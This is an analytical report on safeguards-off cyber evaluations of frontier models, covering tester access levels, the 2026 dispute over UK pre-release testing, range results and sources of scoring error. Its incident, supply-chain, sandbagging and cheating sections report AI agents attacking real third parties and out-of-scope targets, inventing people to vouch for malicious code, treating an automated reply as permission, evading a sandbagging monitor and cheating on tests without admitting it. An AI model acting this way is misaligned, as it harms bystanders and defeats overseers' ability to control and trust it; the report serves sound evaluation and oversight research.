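| AL1 | Send requests before release, read the model's reasoning, disable classifiers, use a version without harmlessness training | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance; obvious dangers and weaknesses |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model, adjust how it picks words, see word probabilities and classifier responses | At least 20 business days | More reliable estimates of capability and more targeted tests of safeguards |
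| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal activity, and examine the classifiers directly | More than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate estimates, including of hidden abilities |

A safeguards-off test like AISI's needs only part of AL1, the lowest access level. Charnock and colleagues still consider AL1 a large improvement on having no access before release. Without that access, testers have to use the commercial product with its safeguards on, and request limits may leave them with too few runs for a statistically useful result.

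For cyber scores, the most valuable item in AL1 is the version of the model without harmlessness training, often called "helpful-only". Disabling the classifiers removes p from the measurement, and using a helpful-only version should also remove most of r, leaving something close to k. The different training could still change the model's skill a little. Access to the model's reasoning lets the tester see whether the agent failed to find a flaw or found one but decided not to exploit it.

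AL2 would let a tester measure both capabilities in one experiment. Suppose, as an invented example, that the classifiers record their verdicts without blocking anything, and the agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs. If the classifiers would have flagged 36 of those 40 before the agent finished, its underlying capability is 40% and its exposed capability, without fallback, is about 4%. A real user might rephrase a blocked request, but the method would avoid comparing two separate sets of runs, which can differ by chance alone.

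The other additions mainly help testers find hidden ability and reduce uncertainty. Fine-tuning, or further training on the tester's own data, can bring out skills that the model does not show when prompted. With word probabilities, the tester needs fewer samples for a precise estimate. At AL3, the tester can also look inside the model for signs of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that outside evaluators had not yet tried such full access on closed models, though Goodfire's new work at OpenAI may involve nearly that much.

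More information helps testers even when their access to the model stays the same. At AL1, the developer tells them about the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), the product's tools and the safeguards it has installed. A tester who knows that the system prompt forbids exploit code will not mistake the resulting refusals for a lack of skill. AL2 adds descriptions of the developer's own test methods, and AL3 adds full internal reports and transcripts. Without the reports and transcripts, outsiders may have to trust the developer's account of its results. For example, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

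Access time matters more as tasks grow longer. GPT-6 Astra's median time to solve Zero Energy was 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security. With five full days of access, a tester could complete about three such runs one after another. Running them in parallel would allow more runs, but would leave little time to read the transcripts, repair a faulty task and run it again. Anthropic gave Apollo Research and AISI less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice considers 20 business days appropriate for most such evaluations.

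The three levels are partly an interpretation of that code, which calls for signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in detail. Charnock and colleagues conclude that signatories probably have to provide AL1, including the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, but acknowledge that the code can be read in other ways. They did not measure how much a cyber score changes from one level to the next, so the last column of the table is based on arguments and on studies of open models.

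Deeper access also creates risks for the developer. A malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and a leak of a tester's notes could show others how to get past the filters. Charnock and colleagues believe that developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts and recording everything they do. They think the leading companies could provide AL2 today.

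### Who decides what gets tested

Even when testers get all the access in AL3, the developer in a voluntary arrangement still chooses the evaluators, the start date and the checkpoint they receive. The model may also change during the test period, so the released version can differ from the one the evaluators examined. The developer's choices can bias the public record even if every published result is correct. For example, if a company withholds the models it is most worried about, the remaining ones look safer than its full range.

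The dispute over Mythos 5.1 showed how little control AISI has over its access to models. Anthropic launched the model on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI for pre-release testing, the Financial Times reported. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. IT Pro reported that comparable US organisations did get access. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

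Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision when The Next Web reported it, so the two possible explanations are guesses. One is government pressure, because only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time. But Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that Mythos 5 had been under a similar restriction and AISI was still allowed to test it. The other is the incident at AISI in July, after which Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations. The timing fits, but the incident alone would not explain why American testers got the model.

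The missing test mattered because Anthropic claimed an improvement in the behaviour AISI had uncovered. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that these simulations do not predict real-world behaviour. AISI was well placed to check the result but could not do so before launch.

Later that month, Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House had asked for a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, and quoted the explanation "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. The White House request makes government pressure a more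 plausible explanation for the Mythos 5.1 decision too, but the request came more than three weeks after that launch.

Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that British officials already feared Washington would become the only place where anyone reviews frontier models. That would be a loss for measurement even if the American tests were excellent, because the US framework is unpublished and outsiders could not tell whether a low score meant that a model lacked an ability or that it was tested with its safeguards on.

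The White House reversed its position in October. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited reports in The Telegraph that British officials could again test advanced US models. A day later, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would keep its pre-release access, as *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported. AISI's December report on two OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled is consistent with continued access. The report covers no Anthropic model, but The Jakarta Post reported that AISI plans to test other companies' models on the same network. A request from the White House interrupted the arrangement once, and another could do so again.

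Outside testers and developers also draw on the same small pool of specialists. The US company SpecterOps helped AISI build Zero Energy, and its chief technology officer praised GPT-5.6-Cyber in OpenAI's launch announcement after early access to the model. Research on access rules has similar ties to developers. Google supported *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which drew on consultations with 39 experts. Neither connection shows that anyone altered a result, but test reports should disclose both so that readers can take them into account.

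### The July 2026 incidents

Disabling safeguards also puts people outside the test at risk. The AISI incident happened during a comparison of two simulated networks. The comparison used seven models in 122 runs, with classifiers off and internet access so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer spotted the code and rejected it.

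Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), 1 of Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the other five models' 44. The runs affected one another, so the difference between Mythos 5 and Sol is less clear than it looks. One Mythos 5 agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and OpenAI says Sol reused login credentials that another company's agent had left in public view.

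Mistakes in the test contributed to agents going beyond their limits. In some runs, faulty instructions made it appear that the agent could not solve the task any other way. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed which networks were in scope and named several systems as out of bounds, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI does not think these errors fully explain the behaviour, since some agents went beyond their limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

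On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about a separate incident. Its capture-the-flag tests were supposed to be cut off from the internet, and the models were told that they were. A configuration mistake left the connection open, and the name of a fictional target happened to match a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used credentials it found there. Irregular had not identified any impact beyond that site's own data when OpenAI published its account.

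The two incidents need different fixes. AISI deliberately allowed internet access but underestimated what newer models would do with it. Irregular had intended to isolate its models, so it needed a check that the isolation worked. Better instructions to the agent would have helped little.

AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of its first alert. Teams must now justify internet access for each evaluation, whereas before it was the default on these networks. AISI is also adding finer controls on what an agent can reach, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. An update on 1 October described the security changes already made and the work still to do. Tighter network controls may lower some scores, so results from before and after August may not be comparable.

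OpenAI announced on 4 August that it would review its part in outside testing. The review covers how it identifies high-risk evaluations, agrees their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It also covers isolation, credential handling, monitoring, when to stop a test, and incident reporting. Irregular paused the affected evaluations, added safeguards to its test environment, and began writing a paper on safe practice, which OpenAI plans to contribute to.

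These measures make tests less likely to harm bystanders. They may also give the developer more influence over tests of its own models, because a company that reviews each request for lowered safeguards can refuse the ones it finds inconvenient. If the company published its criteria and every refusal, readers could distinguish a safety precaution from an attempt to avoid a bad result.

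## Results of government and contracted tests with safeguards off

AISI and Irregular have used special access to measure how far the strongest models get in an attack. AISI has published results from three simulated networks, and Irregular has tested GPT-6 Astra on several sets of tasks in cooperation with OpenAI. AISI also ran a simulation to see what a model attempts without being told to. Test conditions differ, and the testers do not always state whether safeguards were off.

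| Test | Starting position | Limit per run | Runs per model | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (AISI) | Inside the network | 100 million tokens | 10 | Not stated |
| Cooling Tower (AISI) | Inside the network | 100 million tokens | 10 for the model that solved it | Not stated |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | Outside by design, partly inside in practice | Not given in press reports | 12 for each Astra model | Off |
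| FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Varies by task | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated by Irregular; "reduced" according to OpenAI |
| Supply-chain simulation (AISI) | Inside a simulation, with a limited assignment | Not given in press reports | Not given in press reports | Classifiers off |

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines split into four subnets. The attack runs from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that its 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network. The network has no defenders or defensive software, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alerts.

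Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of that lead came from the three complete runs, which account for 96 of the 220 steps completed across all ten. The seven failed runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

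A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Digital Watch had reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 from AISI's earlier test, and AISI does not explain the change. Differences of this size are weak evidence of a difference in capability. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally capable and finished nine of their 20 runs between them, the newer one would still finish six or more about 18% of the time.

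The results on Cooling Tower make it more likely that the newer checkpoint is a real improvement. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April checkpoint could not complete it, while the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier failure was not good evidence that the model was weak against industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. AISI concludes that estimates of capability can change noticeably with a later version of the same model, so a published score needs to name the checkpoint as well as the model.

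Neither AISI post states whether the safeguards were off. They almost certainly were for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI's default filters stopped that model on every ExploitGym task, and it could hardly have finished a 32-step attack with them on. Mythos Preview has no similar test with filters on. Its three complete runs show that any safeguards still in place did not block everything, but they could have ended some of the other seven runs. It is therefore safest to treat the 30% completion rate as a minimum for that checkpoint under AISI's conditions.

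### Zero Energy

AISI expected ranges without defences to become so easy that they would no longer distinguish between the best models, and it planned harder ones. The Zero Energy range, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, took five months to design, build and secure. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security.

The network has three separate Active Directory forests, for corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is the Windows service that manages users and machines, and a forest is a self-contained installation of it, so an attacker who takes over one forest does not automatically control the others. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, which keeps their credentials off ordinary machines. The network also has single sign-on, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection software, which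 detects and blocks attacks on individual machines.

Unlike in its earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a route to the goal, so nobody could be sure beforehand that the task had a solution. AISI told the agents only to recover the Administrator's password hash and gave them no hints.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
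| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which makes a success rate below about 78% unlikely but does not prove that it always succeeds. The press reports do not give the number of attempts for Sol, but even three failures would be hard to attribute to chance, given how consistently the Astra models succeeded.

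The Jakarta Post reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took "just over five hours". That was its fastest run, which lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical run took three times as long.

The newer model costs less to run partly because its token prices are lower. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra for input and output, and 60% less for cached input, which is text the system has already processed. The median run used 73.1 million tokens. At list prices, a bill of $168 for that many tokens is possible only if at least three quarters of them were cached input. The same run would have cost about $240 at GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the price cut explains a little over a quarter of the $261 difference between the models. The rest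 presumably comes from using fewer tokens.

AISI's staff had not expected any model released in 2026 to solve the range, and the way the models worked also surprised them. The agents designed experiments to test their hypotheses about unfamiliar services and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. The agents had no internet connection, so they could not download a missing tool or look up a technique.

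#### What the result covers

Help Net Security lists disabled safeguards first among AISI's caveats. The Romanian news report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* (cursdeguvernare.ro) adds that AISI monitored the agents separately to keep them within the limits of the test. The agents were therefore supervised even with the developer's safeguards off.

The most important caveat is that a mistake in the router's configuration gave the agents more access than AISI intended. AISI meant them to start outside the protected systems and break into the outward-facing machines first. Instead, they could forge connections that seemed to come from inside. This let them reach internal services and domain controllers, the servers that check Windows logins, without first taking over an outward-facing machine. They still had no login credentials. AISI calls this "assumed compromise", meaning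 that the test starts as if an attacker had already got in.

Zero Energy therefore provides little evidence about breaking into a company from outside. It does show what the models could do once they could reach the internal systems. The fault made its starting position more like that of The Last Ones, where agents start with that access, but Zero Energy still had defences that The Last Ones lacks. Sol probably ran on the same faulty network, and if so, the fault does not explain why the Astra models did better. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test starts from outside and inside the network separately.

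Some protections were also missing. AISI had turned off a group of Windows features that includes Credential Guard, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. Credential Guard isolates login secrets from the rest of the system, so an attacker on a real network might have found it harder to collect credentials. The machines also lacked security updates released from September 2026 onwards. No security team was watching, so the test could not show whether the agents would have escaped detection for the 15 hours of a typical run.

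Other differences from a real company could have made the test harder or easier. Zero Energy was small and had no cloud services, while most organisations depend on cloud systems for logins. It also had no real users to deceive and no neglected old machines, both of which attackers often exploit. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without help, because the NCSC often sees weaker security practices.

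Mathur calls the simulated network "weakly defended", which fits the absence of people to respond, but AISI's description of it as hardened fits the technical defences better. The goal was also narrow. The agents had to recover one administrator's password hash, which would give an attacker great power over the research systems, but they did not have to find valuable files, take them out unnoticed or keep their access.

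### Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real products as well as simulated attacks. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite contains 226 challenges against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. In each challenge, the model gets a security objective that the tester can verify, with no planted weakness or prepared route. Some challenges require the model to find a new flaw, while others can be solved by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic setup. Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34.

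| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular's difficulty levels are predictions, and except for Elite they are a poor guide to how hard the challenges were for these models. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Astra's lead at each of the three lower levels is stronger evidence of an improvement.

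It is reasonable to conclude from Astra's score of zero at the Elite level that it rarely succeeds there, but not that it never could. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, they imply that the suite has at most about 30 Elite challenges. A model with a 5% chance of solving each of 30 challenges would fail all of them about one time in five.

Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol missed. One was in a widely used open-source database system, including its latest release at the time, and let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, so an attack on an ordinary user would have needed a further flaw to escape the sandbox. These discoveries are better evidence of what a model could do to real systems than solving puzzles with planted flaws, but they reveal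 little about how often it would succeed against a target the attacker chose.

CyScenarioBench tests complete multi-stage operations, in which the model must plan, adapt and recover from mistakes. Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 scenarios, but that figure depends on the number of attempts allowed, which Irregular does not state.

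The gap was much smaller on Irregular's short, tightly scoped tasks, the Atomic Challenges. Astra succeeded 100% of the time in simulated network attacks and Sol 94%. In vulnerability research and exploitation, Astra scored 100% and Sol 85%. In evasion, which means avoiding security controls and detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. The evasion result is relevant to Zero Energy, where nobody was watching the network. Astra was much better than Sol at finding a way through a network but apparently little better at going unnoticed, although the Atomic suite has only 22 tasks in total.

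Irregular and AISI also reported different results for GPT-6 Astra against strong defences. Irregular found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", while AISI reported success against a hardened network in every completed run. They probably mean different things by "hardened". An individual product can have few exploitable flaws, whereas a company network consists of many connected systems, and an attacker may find a way in through their configuration even if each product is sound. The missing protections and the router fault on Zero Energy could also explain some of the difference, as could a larger budget or more time. The results are compatible, but neither shows that Astra can defeat a network with every protection on and a security team responding.

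Irregular's assessment does not mention safeguards. OpenAI says its recent external tests used reduced safeguards, but "reduced" could mean that some checks remained. Irregular also does not report how often either model refused, so the scores are minimum estimates of what the models can do.

### What GPT-6 Astra attempted without instructions

AISI told the models to attack in Zero Energy, but in the supply-chain simulation it gave them a security test with a limited scope and recorded whether they attacked software outside that scope. A high score in the simulation therefore means that the model often exceeded its assignment. AISI switched off the cyber classifiers for the simulation too, because they could have blocked an attack before AISI saw how far the model would go.

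GPT-6 Astra completed an attack outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The article does not give the number of runs. If Astra and Sol had the same number, the smallest that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

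AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, because unclear instructions could explain some of the attacks. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

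The automated reply makes the rate harder to apply to real use, because a human supervisor could have answered no and the model might then have stopped. But many companies run agents for hours without anyone available to answer, and in that setting an ambiguous automatic reply is realistic. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. Its staff reviewed the transcripts and earlier incidents, and concluded that similar behaviour outside a simulation was possible.

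These percentages should not be ranked with the scores from Zero Energy or FrontierCyber. Only successful attempts count, so Astra tried at least 29.2% of the time. It would probably succeed much more often if a tester ordered the same attack. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this activity, but AISI thinks it may also be necessary to isolate and monitor the agent.

### Differences between models and the missing comparison

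Across the tests, models differed greatly even when testers had similar access to them. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in nearly every comparison. It led by 6 percentage points on Irregular's short network tasks, but by 32 on CyScenarioBench and 100 on Zero Energy.

Part of this pattern arises because errors accumulate over a long attack. A model that has a 94% chance of getting through each step and cannot recover from a failure would finish a 32-step attack only about 14% of the time, while a model that never failed a step would always finish. A small difference on short tasks can therefore become a very large one on a range. The Atomic Challenges are not the steps of Zero Energy, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a result of 100% against 0% does not mean the weaker model has no relevant skill.

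Refusals could also have widened or narrowed the gap between Astra's and Sol's scores. Sol refused almost all the requests in OpenAI's completion test, and if it had also refused to attack Zero Energy, readers could infer nothing about its skill from its score of zero. The press reports do not mention refusals, and AISI would probably have noticed them. Astra refused more often than Sol on OpenAI's jailbreak tests, so its higher scores are less likely to have come from a greater willingness to help. A count of each model's refusals would establish whether they affected the gap.

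None of the published accounts of these tests describes a repeat with safeguards on. According to UNIAN's Ukrainian news report *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, OpenAI said after the Zero Energy results that the public GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and requires separate verification for its cyber functions. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that OpenAI built the earlier Astra to refuse advanced cyber tasks. Both statements describe how OpenAI intends the products to behave, and neither gives a success rate for an ordinary customer on any of these tests.

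ExploitGym is still the most relevant measurement. In it, default filters reduced GPT-5.5's score to zero. A customer who openly asked the public GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a network like Zero Energy would probably get a similar result, but ExploitGym tested an older model and older filters. AISI could check by repeating its 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra through an ordinary account. At the median cost per run, the tokens would cost about $2,000 in total, or much less if the filters stopped the runs early.

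## Why a test with safeguards off can still give the wrong figure

Switching off the classifiers removes one large error from a cyber score, but others remain. The score can be too low because the model refuses, runs out of budget, lacks a tool or deliberately underperforms. It can be too high because the model cheats, remembers a known solution or attacks a network that nobody is defending.

### Refusals, budgets and missing tools

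Removing the classifiers does not remove the refusals a model learned in training, and GPT-5.4 still refused on 36 ExploitGym tasks. Testers correct for these refusals in different ways, and the method can change the conclusion. The clearest example comes from biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63.3% on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, below OpenAI's warning threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as a success, the score rose to 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions, which would give about 86% on this test. OpenAI describes no such adjustment for its cyber benchmarks.

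Testing a version of the model trained without refusals is a more direct solution, but its results are also uncertain. OpenAI gave several biology tests to versions of Astra with and without refusals. The version without refusals did worse on a test about protein function (0.35 against 0.40) and better on one about viruses entering cells (0.45 against 0.42). Differences this small could come from chance or from side effects of the different training.

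A low token budget can make a test understate a model's ability. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular gave models much larger budgets than testers normally allow. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

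AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the trend continued, the model would score about 35% with 100 million tokens. The score must level off at some point, but a test that stops while it is still rising cannot show where.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, and found that the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a skilled person would take. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester with a 10-million-token limit would have recorded no complete attacks on the range, even for models that can finish it.

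Small token budgets also hide progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the tasks a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget. AISI used the 2.5-million-token limit when it estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, so the true pace may have been faster.

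Even 100 million tokens may be too few to measure a model's full ability. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still getting further on The Last Ones when it reached that limit. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also reports no plateau on AISI's ranges in tests of seven earlier models. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Larger budgets probably help more in hacking because an agent can run an exploit, see that it failed and try again.

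Testing is expensive mainly because many tasks are each run several times. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60.

Weak scaffolding and a lack of human help can also lower a score. AISI and Irregular could not say exactly how much of their result came from the scaffold and how much from the model. OpenAI deliberately excluded human help when it tested Astra on a browser and an operating system. Its experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends, as a researcher working with an agent normally would. Astra still built a working browser exploit in 29 hours. A skilled team using the model might need less time or succeed against harder targets, but the test did not measure this.

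#### Internet access

A test's internet setting can make the score too low or too high. An agent without a connection cannot download a missing tool, read documentation or look up a published exploit, all of which a real attacker could do, but one with a connection can also search for the answer to the test.

AISI used to accept that second risk. In a statement quoted by the news site CyberScoop, it called internet access "standard in our cyber testing". It restricted access after the July 2026 incidents, and the agents on Zero Energy had no internet access. Irregular also tested Astra without public internet access. OpenAI used an updated version of ExploitGym that keeps the agent offline and stops it from installing packages, partly to prevent shortcuts.

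None of these testers has published results for the same tasks with and without an internet connection, so the size of the effect is unknown. It may be small for the strongest models, since the agents on Zero Energy built the tools they lacked. A tester could measure it by comparing an offline run with a run where the agent has a local library of common tools and manuals. A third run with full internet access would show how much the open web adds, although some of that gain could come from cheating.

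### Deliberate underperformance

A model that sandbags, or deliberately performs below its ability, would score too low on a test without visibly refusing. To test whether its models could do this unnoticed, OpenAI instructed them to sandbag. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol complied, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%.

OpenAI then used a second model to look for signs of sandbagging in the written reasoning. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a set of coding tasks, it caught none of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which checks the model's actions as well as its reasoning, caught 2.1% on the coding tasks. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by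 the model.

These results show that Astra can hide sandbagging when told to, but not that it sandbags on its own. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which the model is told to evade monitoring. In the multiple-choice test, Astra did not conceal what it was doing when OpenAI told it only that a monitor was reading its reasoning.

Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety-related tasks, according to the news site Transformer. But AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. Neither Williams's worry nor AISI's test was about hacking tasks.

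A model can hide sandbagging only among its failures, so sandbagging matters little on tests where the model almost always succeeds. Astra recovered the password hash in every completed run on Zero Energy, so it had no failures there in which to hide sandbagging. It could have sandbagged on Irregular's seven Elite challenges, none of which it solved, although so few failures could also be due to chance. Reading the transcripts may not show whether a model sandbagged if it can control what its reasoning reveals. A score of zero is therefore weaker evidence of inability for Astra than for Sol, whose reasoning usually revealed its sandbagging.

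### Cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action that a model takes to reach its goal through a shortcut, a workaround or an unintended solution. A model can cheat in this sense without meaning to deceive anyone. Common examples are searching the internet for the solution, attacking a machine that is not the target, and probing the test software to see if it leaks the flag.

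Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* reports that AISI checked 475 runs for each of five models and published the results in July 2026. AISI had not prompted any of the models to cheat. The percentages below are from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Approximate number of runs |
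|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is too large to be due to chance if the runs were independent, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tries to cheat, and thinks the details of training matter more.

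An attempt to cheat doesn't always raise the score, because it may fail or the model may go on to solve the task properly. A failed attempt can even lower the score by using up tokens the agent needed for the real attack. GPT-5.4's detected attempts could have raised its score on these runs by at most 14.1 points, and only if every one of them succeeded, went uncorrected and replaced a failure.

AISI also reads the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results without being caught. This is a good reason to trust them more than scores from an automatic grader alone. However, reviewers could still have missed some cheating, and AISI expects it to become harder to detect as models improve.

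The counts in the table are lower bounds for a similar reason. AISI searched the runs with an automated monitor, which can miss cases. AISI had adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on known examples of cheating. The counts are strict lower bounds only if almost no false alarms remain, and AISI's post doesn't include a false-alarm rate.

Reading a model's written reasoning gives only limited help in finding the missed cases. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the forbidden action in 87% of its cheating cases, and that Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the action in 40% of its cases. Asking the models afterwards did not work well either, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

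Faulty tasks make the problem worse. In one AISI test, a configuration mistake made the task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. A model can pass such a task only by cheating, so a benchmark with many faulty tasks could rank a model that cheats above a more capable one that does not.

Cheating can also be evidence of skill, because breaking into the test software is itself hacking and a criminal would not follow the tester's rules. ExploitGym rejected 69 of the flags that Mythos Preview captured, mostly because the model had used a different flaw from the one it was given. Excluding those runs gives the right score for the assigned task, but it may understate how dangerous the model would be to the same software outside a test.

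### Known solutions and easy targets

A model may also score too high because its training data contained the answer. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, and OpenAI believes that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the bug it was given, a 2023 flaw in the V8 browser engine. It then recalled a different V8 bug from 2024 and used it to run its own code.

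The scoring method raises the figure further. OpenAI gives each model five attempts at each of the 41 vulnerabilities and awards full credit if any attempt achieves code execution. A model that succeeds only once in five attempts on each task would still score 100%.

To check how much memory contributed, OpenAI built a second version of the benchmark using only vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still achieved code execution much more often than Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws. Memory therefore doesn't fully explain its lead, although the 100% is a poor estimate of its performance on unfamiliar flaws. Remembered exploits are still useful against organisations that have not installed the relevant updates.

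Easy targets cause a different error. When a model takes over a network that has no active defenders, its score is correct for that network but too high as an estimate for a company with a security team. On The Last Ones, where alarms carry no penalty, an agent can use noisy methods that might get it caught within minutes elsewhere. Zero Energy was harder, but a router fault gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended.

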